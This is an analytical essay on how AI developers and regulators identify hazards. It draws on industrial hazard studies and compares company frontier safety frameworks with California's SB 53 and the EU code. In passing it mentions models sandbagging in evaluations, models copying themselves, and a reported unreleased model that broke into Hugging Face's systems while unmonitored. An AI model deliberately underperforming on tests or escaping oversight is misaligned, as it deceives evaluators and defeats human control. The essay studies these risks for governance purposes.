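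Some hazards don't show up in tests. A model may "sandbag", or perform below its real ability, during an evaluation. Other harms come from the number of people who rely on a model. Slightly wrong financial advice looks trivial in testing, but the same advice given to five million savers on one morning might move a market. Ziosi and colleagues note that developers often assess a model early, whereas many serious harms emerge only after other companies have built it into their products.

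Incident databases record past failures, which can help a team that has thought only about spectacular attacks notice more ordinary ones. A developer might read about a chatbot that invented court cases and then check whether its own model invents medical studies. Ziosi and colleagues mention two such databases, the AI Incident Database and the OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor.

However, many such databases depend on voluntary reports, so they tend to contain the incidents that attracted attention, which are not necessarily the most likely or the most serious. Near misses may never reach them. A hospital that caught a wrong dose in time has valuable evidence about a model, but the developer may never hear of it. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) assessed 24 countries and found that fewer than 30% had reasonably stable arrangements in areas including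 incident reporting and the sharing of near misses.

### How much competent searches miss

To measure completeness, researchers need to know how many hazards there were to find. In *Safety Hazard Identification on Construction Projects*, Carter and Smith (2006) examined method statements, the documents in which builders explain how they will do a job safely, from three British construction projects. For each statement, they compared the hazards it identified with those it should have identified based on existing knowledge.

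At most 6.7% of the method statements identified every hazard. The highest level of hazard identification was 89.9% on a nuclear project, 72.8% on a railway project and 66.5% on a project that combined railway and general construction work. Three projects are too few to show that the nuclear industry is better at identifying hazards. The standard was lenient because it did not count unknown hazards as omissions. Building sites have familiar dangers, such as falls and moving vehicles, but their managers still left many of them out.

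*Oversights and Omissions in Process Hazard Analyses* (Kaszniak, 2009) examined accidents that the US Chemical Safety Board had investigated. Although OSHA's rules required hazard analyses, companies kept misapplying the techniques, so some hazards remained undetected or unappreciated. According to MacGregor, Kaszniak's review covered 21 major incidents between 1998 and 2008, which killed 39 people and injured 282. The most common failing was that analysts had not identified a credible cause of an accident.

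Kaszniak's review cannot show how often hazard analyses fail, because it started with accidents the Board had investigated. A plant whose analysts found every important hazard may never have had such an accident. The review does show that analysts can miss deadly hazards even when the law requires them to search and they have established methods and decades of practice to draw on.

MacGregor examined whether ordinary studies were better than the ones that preceded disasters. MacGregor took three real HAZOP studies of oil and gas facilities, all with experienced leaders, and analysed the same facilities using Process Flow Failure Modes. In this method, analysts follow the material through the plant and imagine each component failing in turn. The method produced 1,682 causes of possible accidents, compared with the 822 that the HAZOP teams had listed.

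The totals are not a fair measure of what HAZOP misses, because they include some duplicates and MacGregor promotes the second method. At one facility, the HAZOP team found almost as many causes as the second method in the first section it discussed, but only a fifth as many in the last. The team may have been tired or short of time. At another, the HAZOP study left some equipment out of its scope, and analysing that equipment later led to 29 recommendations. But the HAZOP teams found some causes that only people who worked at the site could have known about.

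A developer could make the same mistake about scope by studying the model it sells but not the version its own engineers use. In *Recipe for a Complete Process Hazard Analysis*, Tew and Bridges (2017) estimate that most analyses of chemical plants address less than 10% of the hazards during start-up, shutdown and maintenance of a running plant. They work for a consultancy in this field and have an interest in finding gaps, but AI developers could leave similar ones. A search that begins when a model is ready for customers will miss hazards during training and internal testing.

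Even experienced analysts can miss hazards. *Measuring Hazard Identification* (Caseley, Guerra and Froome, 2006) reports older experiments by Suokas in which hazard and operability studies (HAZOP) found 71% of the hazards that later appeared in accident reports. In one of the experiments, the most experienced analyst found the fewest hazards. *Process hazard analysis, hazard identification and scenario definition* (Cameron, Mannan and colleagues, 2017) describes hazard identification as the weakest link in risk assessment and notes that HAZOP does not guarantee completeness.

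### Estimating how many hazards remain

Two teams can estimate how complete their searches for hazards are by searching independently and comparing their lists. The calculation, known as capture-recapture, is the same one biologists use to estimate how many fish live in a lake. They catch some fish, tag them and put them back. If half the fish in a second catch have tags, the first catch probably included about half the fish in the lake.

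Suppose the first team finds 12 hazards in a model and the second finds 10, with 6 on both lists. The second team found 6 of the first team's 12, or half. If it found half of all the hazards too, then its 10 are half of the total:

estimated total = 12 × 10 ÷ 6 = 20

Together the teams found 12 + 10 − 6 = 16 different hazards, so about 4 remain. The calculation doesn't identify them, but it is a reason for the company to keep looking.

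The estimate assumes that the teams work independently and that no hazard is much easier to find than the others. Neither assumption holds when the teams have the same training. They have read the same reports and red-teamed the same earlier models, so they tend to notice the same familiar hazards and overlook the same strange ones. Their lists overlap more than those of independent teams would, which makes the search look more complete than it is.

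An invented example shows how large the error can be. A model has 30 hazards, of which 10 are familiar and 20 are not. Each team has a 90% chance of finding any familiar hazard and a 10% chance of finding any unfamiliar one. On average, they get these results:

| Type of hazard | Actual number | Found by each team | Found by both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 10 | 9 | 8.1 |
| Unfamiliar | 20 | 2 | 0.2 |
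| All | 30 | 11 | 8.3 |

The formula gives 11 × 11 ÷ 8.3, or about 15 hazards in total. The teams have found about 14 between them, so they would conclude that one remains. In fact about 16 remain, nearly all of them unfamiliar.

Hiring teams with different backgrounds reduces this error but can cause an overestimate, which is the safer mistake for a company to make. If a group of hackers and a group of doctors search the same model, they may look in such different places that their lists hardly overlap, and the estimated total will be too high.

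Caseley and colleagues tried the calculation on a real project. Two companies competing for a British defence contract separately analysed the hazards of their proposed equipment, using the same requirements and safety standard. Halfway through, one had listed 45 hazards and the other 33, with 22 in common. (These figures leave out some optional extras that the customer later abandoned.) The formula gives an estimated total of 67.5, and the companies had found 56 between them. By the end they had listed 40 and 41, with 35 in common, which makes 46 found out of an estimated 47 or so. Each company alone had found 85% to 88% of that estimated total.

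This looks like a large improvement, but both teams used HAZOP, checklists and their experience of similar projects, so they probably shared some blind spots. Comparing the lists also took judgement. One company had recorded a stressful environment, poor training and poor manuals as three hazards, while the other had recorded only "human error". A different auditor made the second comparison and may have been more willing to count entries as matches. The estimated total fell by about 20 between the two comparisons, which better searching alone would hardly explain.

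The exercise was useful even if the estimate was wrong. One company had listed excessive vibration and the other inadequate ventilation, and neither had thought of the other's hazard. The Ministry of Defence told the winning company about some hazards it might have missed.

Matching entries would be harder for a general-purpose model. "Helps with cyberattacks" could count as one hazard or several hundred, and the estimate would change accordingly. The formula also assumes that the number of hazards stays the same during the search, but a developer may add hazards whenever it connects a model to another tool.

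### The Nimrod safety case

Analysts can also overlook a hazard that is already in their paperwork. On 2 September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft caught fire and exploded over Afghanistan after refuelling in the air. All 14 people on board died. Fuel had leaked onto a hot pipe in a part of the lower fuselage that the crew could not reach and had no automatic fire suppression.

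Haddon-Cave led the official review of the accident, which reported in 2009. His *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (2017) traces the causes of the accident back more than 30 years. Design decisions and modifications from the 1960s onwards had put fuel close to pipes at 400 degrees. The aircraft had leaked fuel in the 1970s and 1980s, but people had come to see the leaks as normal.

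The aircraft's safety case should have been the best opportunity to catch this danger. It took nearly four years and cost more than £400,000, according to the review's findings as quoted in the London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance*. The Ministry of Defence outsourced the work to the original manufacturers. None of the people who flew or maintained the aircraft at its home base took part, and very few of them knew the document existed.

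Haddon-Cave says that 40% of the risks in the safety case, including the fatal one, had not been closed off or properly mitigated. So the people who wrote the case had identified the danger, but they failed to recognise its importance and follow it up. The customer accepted the finished case during a PowerPoint session.

The review blamed a widespread assumption that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown for 30 years. It also found incompetence and cynicism, but the assumption could mislead honest people doing their best too. An AI developer whose model has gone a year without a serious incident could easily make the same mistake. Haddon-Cave objected that safety cases tended to argue that a system was safe instead of examining why it might not be, so he wanted to rename them "risk cases". The review also recommended that front-line operators and maintainers have a major role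 in writing them.

### Events without precedent

The sites' own safety cases did not include the major accidents at a fuel depot in Buncefield, England, and a fertiliser factory in Toulouse, France. *Towards a checklist for identification of atypical event scenarios* attributes this partly to the available methods, which neglect very unlikely or unknown events. But the 2001 Toulouse explosion involved ammonium nitrate, which had long been known to be dangerous. A better search of past incidents would help analysts identify the kinds of accident that are new to them but have happened elsewhere.

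A search for hazards can miss an event that has never happened anywhere. HAZOP teams draw on their knowledge of how equipment fails, and threat modellers on what attackers have done or might plausibly do. Red-teamers can find something new by chance, but they still have to recognise that it is dangerous. For frontier AI, the World Internet Conference says that the conditions that could trigger catastrophic risks are not sufficiently understood.

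Ziosi and colleagues list the systematic identification of events without historical precedent as an open problem. They classify it as a challenge to traditional risk management, which means that solving it requires new research, not just more careful use of existing methods. A related problem is that many developers pay less attention to how customers configure and connect a model than to what the model can do. Ziosi and colleagues regard this as a shortcoming in implementation, so a conscientious company could correct it now.

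A legislature cannot list an unprecedented route to harm either, but it can name harmful outcomes. This makes the search easier because STPA starts with losses and a fishbone diagram starts with a harmful event. A developer that works backwards from a nationwide power cut may find a route it would have missed by starting with the model's known capabilities.

If competent teams miss a tenth of the hazards, a legal duty to identify every hazard would put almost every developer in breach. Baybutt (2003), in *On the Ability of Process Hazard Analysis to Identify Accidents*, warns that after an accident, lawyers may treat a gap in the hazard analysis as evidence of negligence. An omission can look more obvious after the accident than it was beforehand.

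The record of a company's search is better evidence of whether it looked properly for hazards. Ziosi and colleagues recommend that a company's risk register, its list of identified risks, also document the search's scope, assumptions, methods and any later changes. Such a record might show that two independent teams tested a model for months and missed an unusual hazard, or that nobody tested it with the payment system its customers were about to connect.

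## Which risks have AI developers' frameworks covered and left out?

AI developers began choosing which risks to cover in their frontier AI frameworks in 2023, when no law required them to have a framework. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, introduced the idea of such frameworks that year, and its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve companies that have since published one. Most of these companies cover the same few dangers, and hardly any promise to look for new ones.

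### Twelve frameworks and 65 criteria

At a summit in Seoul in 2024, AI companies promised to publish frameworks for managing severe risks. Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google DeepMind, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, NVIDIA, OpenAI and xAI did so, while six others, including Mistral AI and Zhipu AI, had not. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), Stelling, Murray and colleagues scored the twelve frameworks for SaferAI, a French nonprofit that rates how AI companies manage risk.

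They used 65 criteria based on practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria fell under four equally weighted headings: identifying risks, analysing and evaluating them, treating them, and governing the whole process. Within each heading, they gave more weight to the criteria they thought more important.

A framework scored 0% on a criterion if it did not mention the subject, 25% if it partly addressed it, 50% if it addressed it moderately well and 100% if it met the highest possible standard. A firm promise scored higher than a phrase like "we may consider". One researcher first scored three of the headings and another scored governance, then two more checked that the scoring was consistent across companies.

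Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. On risk identification, the median was 16%. OpenAI scored highest, at 32%, and Cohere, Microsoft and Naver scored lowest, at 7%. Stelling and colleagues also calculated what a company would score if it adopted the best practice of any of the twelve on every criterion. It would score 47% on risk identification, almost three times the median but still less than half the marks.

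### Familiar risks and missing searches

Nine of the twelve companies monitored between two and four broad areas of risk. They usually chose from four areas: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. Only Google DeepMind covered all four. OpenAI scored highest for classifying known risks, partly because it divided the dangers of autonomous models into finer categories, such as models that copy themselves or deliberately underperform in tests.

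Nine companies scored 0% for finding new risks, and the other three scored 10%. Amazon and G42 suggested that red-teaming might reveal new risks, and NVIDIA said it might test for "emerging risks", but no company described a process for discovering kinds of risk it had not already listed. Only Meta made any commitment to look for new risks after releasing a model or to add what it found to its analysis.

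In the first version of its framework, OpenAI set up a dedicated programme to identify new categories of risk and acknowledged that its existing list was "almost certainly not exhaustive". This commitment was voluntary, so OpenAI could drop it, and the later version that SaferAI scored contains no such programme. OpenAI still says that it will review its categories periodically.

Most companies did not explain why they had left risks out. Only Anthropic, G42 and OpenAI scored above 10% for this. OpenAI and Meta publish criteria for including a risk but, according to Stelling and colleagues, do not explain how the excluded risks fail to meet them.

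Cohere is unusually explicit about what it leaves out: radiological and nuclear weapons, and models that act autonomously or copy themselves. It argues that studies of these dangers are "limited in their methodological maturity and transparency" and often don't explain clearly how the harm would happen. Because Cohere states its reason, outsiders can dispute it. Weak studies do not show that a risk is low, so the argument better supports waiting to set detailed thresholds than ignoring the subject. But Cohere is not among the five developers that Stelling and colleagues place at the frontier, and it might reasonably leave some of this research to companies with more capable models.

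### How far to trust the scores

SaferAI scored companies' written frameworks, and a company may do more or less than its framework promises. For example, Anthropic described open-ended red-teaming in a 2022 research paper, but the paper could not raise the company's score because SaferAI counted only what was in the framework. The scores also do not measure quality. A company could get full marks for promising an outside audit and then hire an incompetent auditor.

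Scoring also involves judgement. Cohere received no more than 10% for explaining its exclusions, and another assessor might have given it more credit for candour. SaferAI gave Meta 21% overall and Google DeepMind 20%, while AI Lab Watch, which considers a wider range of evidence, gave Meta 5% and Google DeepMind 20%.

The study discloses that SaferAI also helped to write the framework of G42, which came third overall with 24%. This conflict of interest hardly affects the findings on risk identification, where G42 scored 17%, just above the median.

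Stelling and colleagues chose a demanding standard, and they point out that risk management is much younger in AI than in aviation or nuclear power. A median score of 16% therefore doesn't mean that companies overlook 84% of their hazards. The result for new risks is the hardest to dismiss. Judges might disagree over whether a vague sentence about red-teaming deserves 10% or 25%, but none could credit a framework for a systematic search it doesn't describe.

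### How OpenAI dropped persuasion

In April 2025, OpenAI published the second version of its voluntary framework. According to OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company gives its closest attention to a risk only if it meets five criteria:

- **Plausible:** somebody can describe how the capability would lead to severe harm.
- **Measurable:** OpenAI can test for the capability.
- **Severe:** the harm could be death or grave injury for thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage.
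- **Net new:** people could not cause the same harm, at the same scale or cost, with the tools that existed in about 2021.
- **Instantaneous or irremediable:** people would feel the harm at once, or nobody could feasibly put it right.

Three categories met OpenAI's criteria: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI that speeds up AI research. OpenAI moved nuclear and radiological weapons, and models that act autonomously for long periods or copy themselves, to a lower tier of "research categories", which it studies without setting thresholds. It removed persuasion from the framework.

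OpenAI gave reasons for each change. It wrote that persuasion did not fit its criteria and that many of the problems with it needed solutions across society. In the accompanying announcement, *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI promised to deal with persuasion in other ways, such as restricting the use of its products for political campaigns and investigating influence operations. So OpenAI no longer saw mass manipulation as a critical risk, as the headline of Goldman and Kahn's news report *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (2025) stated, but it had not stopped working on it.

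OpenAI did not specify which criterion persuasion failed. Severity seems the most likely, because it is hard to show that propaganda would kill thousands of people. A stolen election might do lasting damage without killing anybody, but that damage counts for little under a test based on deaths and dollars. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, complained that OpenAI was downgrading or excluding key areas of risk, and warned that the framework's list of changes was incomplete.

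OpenAI gave a more specific explanation for nuclear weapons, saying that nobody could fully study the risk outside a classified setting because much of the necessary knowledge is classified and the materials are very hard to obtain. This suggests that OpenAI cannot measure the danger, but it only partly supports the conclusion that the danger is small. Requiring a risk to be measurable tends to exclude dangers that only a government can test for.

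California's SB 53 would not have stopped OpenAI from dropping persuasion, because manipulation is not among the three routes to harm that the law lists. The list does include nuclear and radiological weapons, so a company could not have left those out of the framework that SB 53 requires. The European code would have required OpenAI to keep covering manipulation, at least in the document it writes for European regulators. Neither SB 53 nor the code controls what a company puts in a separate voluntary policy.

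### Later changes at Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI

Google DeepMind, by contrast, added harmful manipulation to version 3.0 of its Frontier Safety Framework in September 2025, and linked the addition to its own research on how AI can manipulate people. SB 53 would not have required or prevented this addition. The European code, published two months before version 3.0, requires every company that signs its safety chapter to address this risk.

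Version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's framework also made some existing commitments vaguer. Version 2.0 set a threshold for models that substantially speed up AI research, and gave doubling the 2020–2024 rate of progress as an example. Version 3.0 refers only to "historical rates". It also merged two cybersecurity thresholds, which had numerical benchmarks, into a single definition. Stelling and colleagues found no clear justification for changes like these. A statutory list of harms would not have prevented these changes, because Google DeepMind kept every heading and weakened only the wording underneath.

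Anthropic publishes a history of changes to its voluntary Responsible Scaling Policy and gives reasons for most of them. According to Anthropic, version 2.1, in March 2025, added a threshold for models that could help a moderately well-funded state programme develop chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and split the threshold for automated AI research into two levels. Anthropic rewrote the whole policy in February 2026 and explained its reasoning at length. The thresholds it described in July 2026 covered the production of chemical and biological weapons, misaligned AI in high-stakes settings, and automated research in fields such as AI development, but no longer covered nuclear or radiological weapons.

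OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it was rewriting its framework again. It had concluded that Astra, an unreleased model, might have reached OpenAI's "critical" threshold for hacking ability, and another unreleased model had broken into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face (Axios, *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*, 2026). OpenAI had not been monitoring the model that escaped. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, explained that the company had underestimated what the model could do (Constantin, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, 2026).

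A longer list of harms would not have helped here, because cyberattacks were already on OpenAI's, California's and Europe's lists. OpenAI knew about this category of harm, but it misjudged a particular model and so missed a hazard within that category.

### Documents written for the law

SB 53 and the European code led some companies to write a second framework. Anthropic published its Frontier Compliance Framework on 19 December 2025 and was the first major AI company to set out how it would comply with the Californian law, according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025). OpenAI followed in May 2026 with its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which serves as its framework under SB 53 and as the public summary of the one it needs under the European code.

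Both companies kept their voluntary policies, although these set thresholds for fewer risks. Anthropic describes its policy as its view of what best practice should be, even where that goes beyond the law or differs from it. OpenAI (2026) similarly calls the Preparedness Framework the "foundation" of its approach, including practices that go beyond legal requirements.

| Risk | SB 53's routes | OpenAI, voluntary | OpenAI, compliance | Anthropic, voluntary | Anthropic, compliance |
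|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical and biological weapons | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Nuclear and radiological weapons | Yes | Research only | Yes, but still developing threat models | No threshold | Yes |
| Cyberattacks | Only by a model without meaningful human oversight | Yes | Yes | Studied, but no threshold | Yes |
| Loss of control | If the model evades control | AI self-improvement, with other parts under research | Yes, but mostly exploratory | Yes | Yes |
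| Harmful manipulation | No | Removed in 2025 | Yes, but exploratory | No threshold | Yes |

The legal documents can also apply to smaller disasters. OpenAI's voluntary framework reserves its closest attention for harm to thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Its compliance framework uses California's figures of 50 deaths or $1 billion. A cyberattack that killed 200 people would be too small for OpenAI's voluntary definition of severe harm but large enough for the legal one. (OpenAI says that its wider safety work addresses many harms below the voluntary threshold.)

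Both companies go beyond SB 53's list in some respects. Their compliance frameworks cover manipulation, and OpenAI's definition of cyber offence includes attacks by human criminals who use a model, most of which SB 53 probably leaves out. Both voluntary policies also address AI that automates AI research, which is a hazard rather than a harm. OpenAI worries that this automation could produce new capabilities faster than people can find and control the risks. SB 53 does not list this hazard, so the law covers it only if it could lead to a listed kind of incident.

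A company can add a risk to its framework and still do little about it. OpenAI's compliance framework has three tiers for weapons, but the example threats in them are chemical and biological. On nuclear weapons, OpenAI repeats almost word for word the 2025 explanation of why it cannot fully study them, and promises further research. Manipulation gets one short paragraph with no tiers, in which OpenAI argues that monitoring after release may work better than testing beforehand. This is plausible for influence operations, because a persuasive message that is harmless in a test may become harmful only when thousands of fake accounts post it.

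But the European code requires measurable levels for manipulation too. The full framework that OpenAI gives to the AI Office may contain levels that the public summary leaves out. If it does not, the code's list has led OpenAI to address manipulation but has not yet produced a way to decide when a model is too manipulative to release.

The legal documents also make changes easier to follow. OpenAI promises to publish a justification within 30 days of any material change to its compliance framework, as SB 53 requires. If it removed a category from that document, as it removed persuasion from the voluntary one, it would have to explain the decision publicly, but it would not need anyone to accept the explanation.

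### Does European law explain the additions?

The European code very probably explains why OpenAI covers manipulation again. The company dropped persuasion in April 2025 and brought it back as manipulation 13 months later, in a document it wrote partly to satisfy the code. SB 53 does not require the category, and OpenAI gave no other reason for including it.

OpenAI seems to have combined two legal texts in its definition of loss of control. It defines the term as the inability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model, which closely follows the European code, and then adds SB 53's list of murder, assault, extortion and theft.

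The evidence about Anthropic is more circumstantial. When it announced its compliance framework in December 2025, it listed cyber offence, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, sabotage and loss of control, but not manipulation. By July 2026, its description of the framework used nearly the same words but included manipulation. Anthropic did not say when or why it added this, and the framework may already have covered manipulation when it was announced. But Anthropic had said in 2025 that it intended to sign the European code.

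In June 2026 Anthropic set out a plan for Congress to regulate advanced AI. The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments* lists the plan's four catastrophic risks as biological weapons, large-scale discovery of software vulnerabilities, loss of control, and AI that automates its own research. The list leaves out manipulation, which Anthropic covers in the framework it uses for regulators.

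It is harder to tell why Google DeepMind added manipulation to its voluntary framework. The company did so soon after the final code appeared, and drafts had listed manipulation from the beginning, so it had plenty of time to prepare for the requirement. But it also had its own research on the subject and could have believed in the risk.

The code's open track covers a wider range of candidate risks but has had much less visible effect. The public descriptions of both compliance frameworks cover only the four compulsory risks. OpenAI says it uses internal research, outside experts and government advice to identify systemic risks, but it does not say which candidates it considered and rejected. If a model miscalculated drug doses and killed 60 hospital patients, the harm would not clearly fit any of OpenAI's four categories.

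A list led OpenAI to restore a risk it had dropped, but the duty to search for other risks has not yet added any category that the public can see. This evidence comes from only two companies, and the full documents in Brussels may discuss more risks than the public ones. Anthropic also studies discrimination, child safety and election integrity outside its thresholds.

### Expert agreement or copying?

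The similarity between frameworks could be a good sign. Biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control appear in company policies, a California statute and a European code, whose writers had different employers and interests. Some companies also publish reasoning that specialists can check. Meta describes scenarios such as a model that carries out an entire break-in to a well-protected corporate network without help. xAI sets out five steps by which somebody might use AI to make a biological or chemical weapon. If many experts examined the evidence and reached the same short list, a company with a very different list would need a good explanation.

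But there is also clear evidence that developers have borrowed from one another. Anthropic says that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted "broadly similar frameworks" within a few months of its own. OpenAI credits Meta's framework with informing its five criteria, and notes that two of its internal reports parallel Anthropic's. METR (2025) has published a framework template that combines the requirements of the European code and SB 53 and marks which passages come from each. A company that started from the template would get the European code's four risks and a process for finding others.

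Matching lists are evidence of a complete search only if their authors worked independently, and companies and legislators have been reading each other's lists for years. Anthropic says that voluntary frameworks helped to shape the laws, and companies now write new frameworks to match those laws, so a danger that the first authors overlooked could stay off every list. Borrowing from other lists is still often sensible. A small developer doesn't have the resources to investigate every danger from the beginning, and SaferAI's figure of 47% shows how much companies could gain by copying one another's best ideas.

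The companies do not copy every risk from each other's lists, which suggests that they exercise some judgement of their own, at least about borderline cases. They have disagreed about manipulation, nuclear weapons and autonomous models, and Cohere left out two risks that several competitors included. Biological weapons and cyberattacks probably appear on so many lists because the people who study them find them alarming.

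If hardly any developers have promised to look for unlisted risks, though, their agreement about the listed ones is little evidence about the rest. A company could provide better evidence by running an open-ended search and publishing all the risks it considered, with its reasons for rejecting any of them. Outsiders could then see whether the company had examined a missing risk or never thought of it.

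## When does a company gain by not finding a hazard?

A sincere, well-funded search still misses some hazards, and a company may also have a financial reason not to look. Searching costs money, and finding a hazard may force the company to delay a release or restrict a product, while much of the harm prevented might have fallen on people outside the company. A short calculation shows when a company does better by not looking.

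### A simple calculation

Suppose an engineer suspects that a new AI model has a dangerous capability. The developer can pay for a search that will find the hazard if it exists. Six quantities matter:

- **s** is the cost of the search.
- **p** is the probability that the hazard is real.
- **m** is the cost of fixing it, including any revenue lost through delay.
- **q** is the probability that a real hazard causes harm if nobody fixes it.
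- **h** is the size of that harm in dollars.
- **r** is the share of the harm that the company expects to bear, for example through damages and lost customers.

Assume for now that the company must fix any hazard it finds. Fixing a real hazard costs m and prevents an expected harm of qh, so society gains from the search if

p(qh − m) > s

The company avoids only its own share of the harm, so it gains if

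p(qrh − m) > s

In an invented example, a company can spend $2 million to search for a hazard that has a 10% chance of being real. Fixing it would cost $50 million. If the hazard is real and nobody fixes it, it has a 2% chance of causing a $10 billion disaster, and the company would bear 10% of the harm.

| | Society | Company |
|---|---|---|
| Expected harm avoided, if the hazard is real | $200m | $20m |
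| Cost of the fix | $50m | $50m |
| Gain from the fix | $150m | −$30m |
| Gain multiplied by the 10% chance that the hazard is real | $15m | −$3m |
| Gain after paying for the search | $13m | −$5m |

The search is an excellent investment for society, but the company would lose $3 million on average even if someone else paid for the search. A cheaper fix would not help much, since even a free one would only let the company break even.

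The company's share of the loss may be small because it cannot pay more than it owns. If it is worth $1 billion, bankruptcy limits its loss to a tenth of a $10 billion disaster. Victims may also fail to prove that the model caused their losses. For some other hazards, the company would bear nearly all of the loss. If a flaw would mainly crash the developer's own service, the developer has nearly as much reason to search for it as society has.

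A manager with a limited testing budget could spend it on the problems that would cost the company most, without anyone at the company doing this calculation or wanting to hide anything.

### How large would a penalty have to be?

A legislature could penalise the company for leaving out a real hazard. If F is the expected penalty, the company gains from the search if

p(qrh + F − m) > s

With the figures above, the expected penalty F must exceed $50 million. The actual fine must be larger if the regulator misses some omissions. If it catches one in five, the fine must exceed $250 million.

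The maximum penalty under California's SB 53 is $1 million per violation. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster (2025), a large developer risks this penalty if it fails to publish or send a required document, makes a prohibited statement, fails to report an incident or breaks its own framework. Overlooking a hazard is not itself on the list, but it could become a violation if the company skipped a search that its framework had promised. Even then, the search would be worthwhile for the company only if the state proved more than 50 violations and obtained the maximum for each.

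SB 53 bans misleading statements about catastrophic risk but exempts those that were reasonable and made in good faith, as the text in AGORA shows. A company could not rely on this exemption if it wrote "we know of no such danger" after finding one. If it had never looked, it could at least claim good faith, and the dispute would then be over whether its statement was reasonable.

Legislators added this exemption late in the bill's passage, when they also cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, according to an analysis for the California Legislature. The vetoed SB 1047 would have allowed much higher penalties, up to 10% of the cost of computing for a first violation and 30% for later ones, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. If the computing for a model cost $500 million, the penalty for a first violation could have reached $50 million.

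The EU's AI Act allows regulators to fine providers of general-purpose models up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of $10 billion, the maximum is $300 million, which would outweigh the gain from an omission if the company expected to pay it for more than one omission in six. For a company with a turnover of $1 billion, the maximum is about $30 million, which would be less than the gain even if the regulator caught every omission. Officials would also have to show that the omission broke the law, which is difficult in itself.

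### Liability for hazards a company knows about

If the company is instead allowed to leave a known hazard alone, it would fix the hazard only if its own share of the expected harm exceeded the cost of the fix. In the example, that share is $20 million and the fix costs $50 million, so the company would do nothing. It would have spent $2 million on the search without protecting anyone.

In practice, a company that knew about a danger is likely to pay more after an accident than one that did not. Its own test results help victims prove their case, and a court may add punitive damages. Let R be the share of the harm that the company expects to bear if it knew, while r remains the share if it did not. After finding the hazard, the company chooses the cheaper of fixing it, which costs m, and leaving it, which costs qRh. It gains from the search if

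p(qrh − the smaller of m and qRh) > s

The table shows its gain from the search before the $2 million cost.

| Share borne if it did not know (r) | Share borne if it knew (R) | What it does after finding the hazard | Gain from searching |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | Leaves it | $0 |
| 10% | 20% | Leaves it | −$2m |
| 10% | 50% | Fixes it | −$3m |
| 50% | 50% | Fixes it | $5m |

Heavier liability for known hazards gives the company more reason to fix them, but also more reason to avoid finding them. With a 20% share, the company would owe more if it knew about the hazard, but not enough to make fixing it worthwhile. With a 50% share, it would fix any hazard it found, so it would prefer not to find one.

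In the last row, the law treats a company that should have known about the hazard the same as one that did. The company no longer saves money by not knowing, and it searches because a $50 million fix is cheaper than $100 million in expected liability. With these figures, it would search whenever the common share exceeded 35%.

### Why a duty to disclose can discourage testing

The economics paper *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2010) models firms that can pay to learn how dangerous their products are. If disclosure is voluntary, a firm publishes good news and withholds bad news. Customers are only somewhat suspicious of silent firms because some of them never investigated, so a firm with bad news can pass for one that didn't look.

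Under mandatory disclosure, firms can no longer hide what they find. This helps customers if firms already have the information, but it also makes the information less valuable to firms, so fewer of them acquire it. In one version of the model, with a straight-line demand curve, the information is worth half as much to the firm as to society under mandatory disclosure. Either mandatory or voluntary disclosure can leave society better off, so Polinsky and Shavell do not recommend one rule for every case.

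If the government could perfectly control how much firms investigate, it could require disclosure without discouraging research. In theory, this supports combining a duty to publish with a duty to identify hazards. But Polinsky and Shavell think regulators know too little to control firms' research well. Under the American rules they cite, bicycle makers had to test brakes for a rider weighing 150 pounds, but not for a heavier one. Mattress makers had to test for resistance to a flame for 30 minutes, but not for toxic smoke.

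The effect of mandatory disclosure also depends on the type of liability. Under negligence, a firm pays only if it took too little care in making the product. Firms in the model take enough care to avoid paying, so the problem with disclosure remains. Under strict liability, a firm pays for the harm even if it was careful. Customers then expect full compensation and do not need to know the risk, so mandatory and voluntary disclosure have the same effect.

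That result depends on the firm being able to pay. It also concerns harm to customers, but most victims of an AI-assisted epidemic would never have bought anything from the developer. Strict liability might make developers search more than they do now, but they would still search too little for hazards that could cause damage greater than the company's assets.

### Paying for what the search reveals

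Pfaff and Sanchirico's *Environmental Self-Auditing* (2000) studies firms that must investigate their own pollution before they can fix it. The investigation can leave documents and witnesses that help a regulator catch the firm. The Coors Brewing Company reviewed its operations in Golden, Colorado, and discovered that spilled beer was causing illegal ethanol emissions. The state then used the company's own disclosure to seek more than $1 million in fines for emissions it would not otherwise have known about.

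When regulators can't catch every firm, the usual remedy is to set the fine at the harm divided by the chance of catching the firm. If a regulator catches 30% of firms that have investigated, it can set the fine at 3.3 times the harm, so that the expected fine equals the harm. But if it catches only 15% of firms that have not investigated, their expected fine is half the harm, so a firm lowers its expected fine by not investigating.

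A negligence rule helps a little, because a firm no longer pays for harms that would cost too much to fix. But for harms worth fixing, a firm that doesn't know about them still gets a lower penalty. Pfaff and Sanchirico conclude that neither rule makes firms investigate enough.

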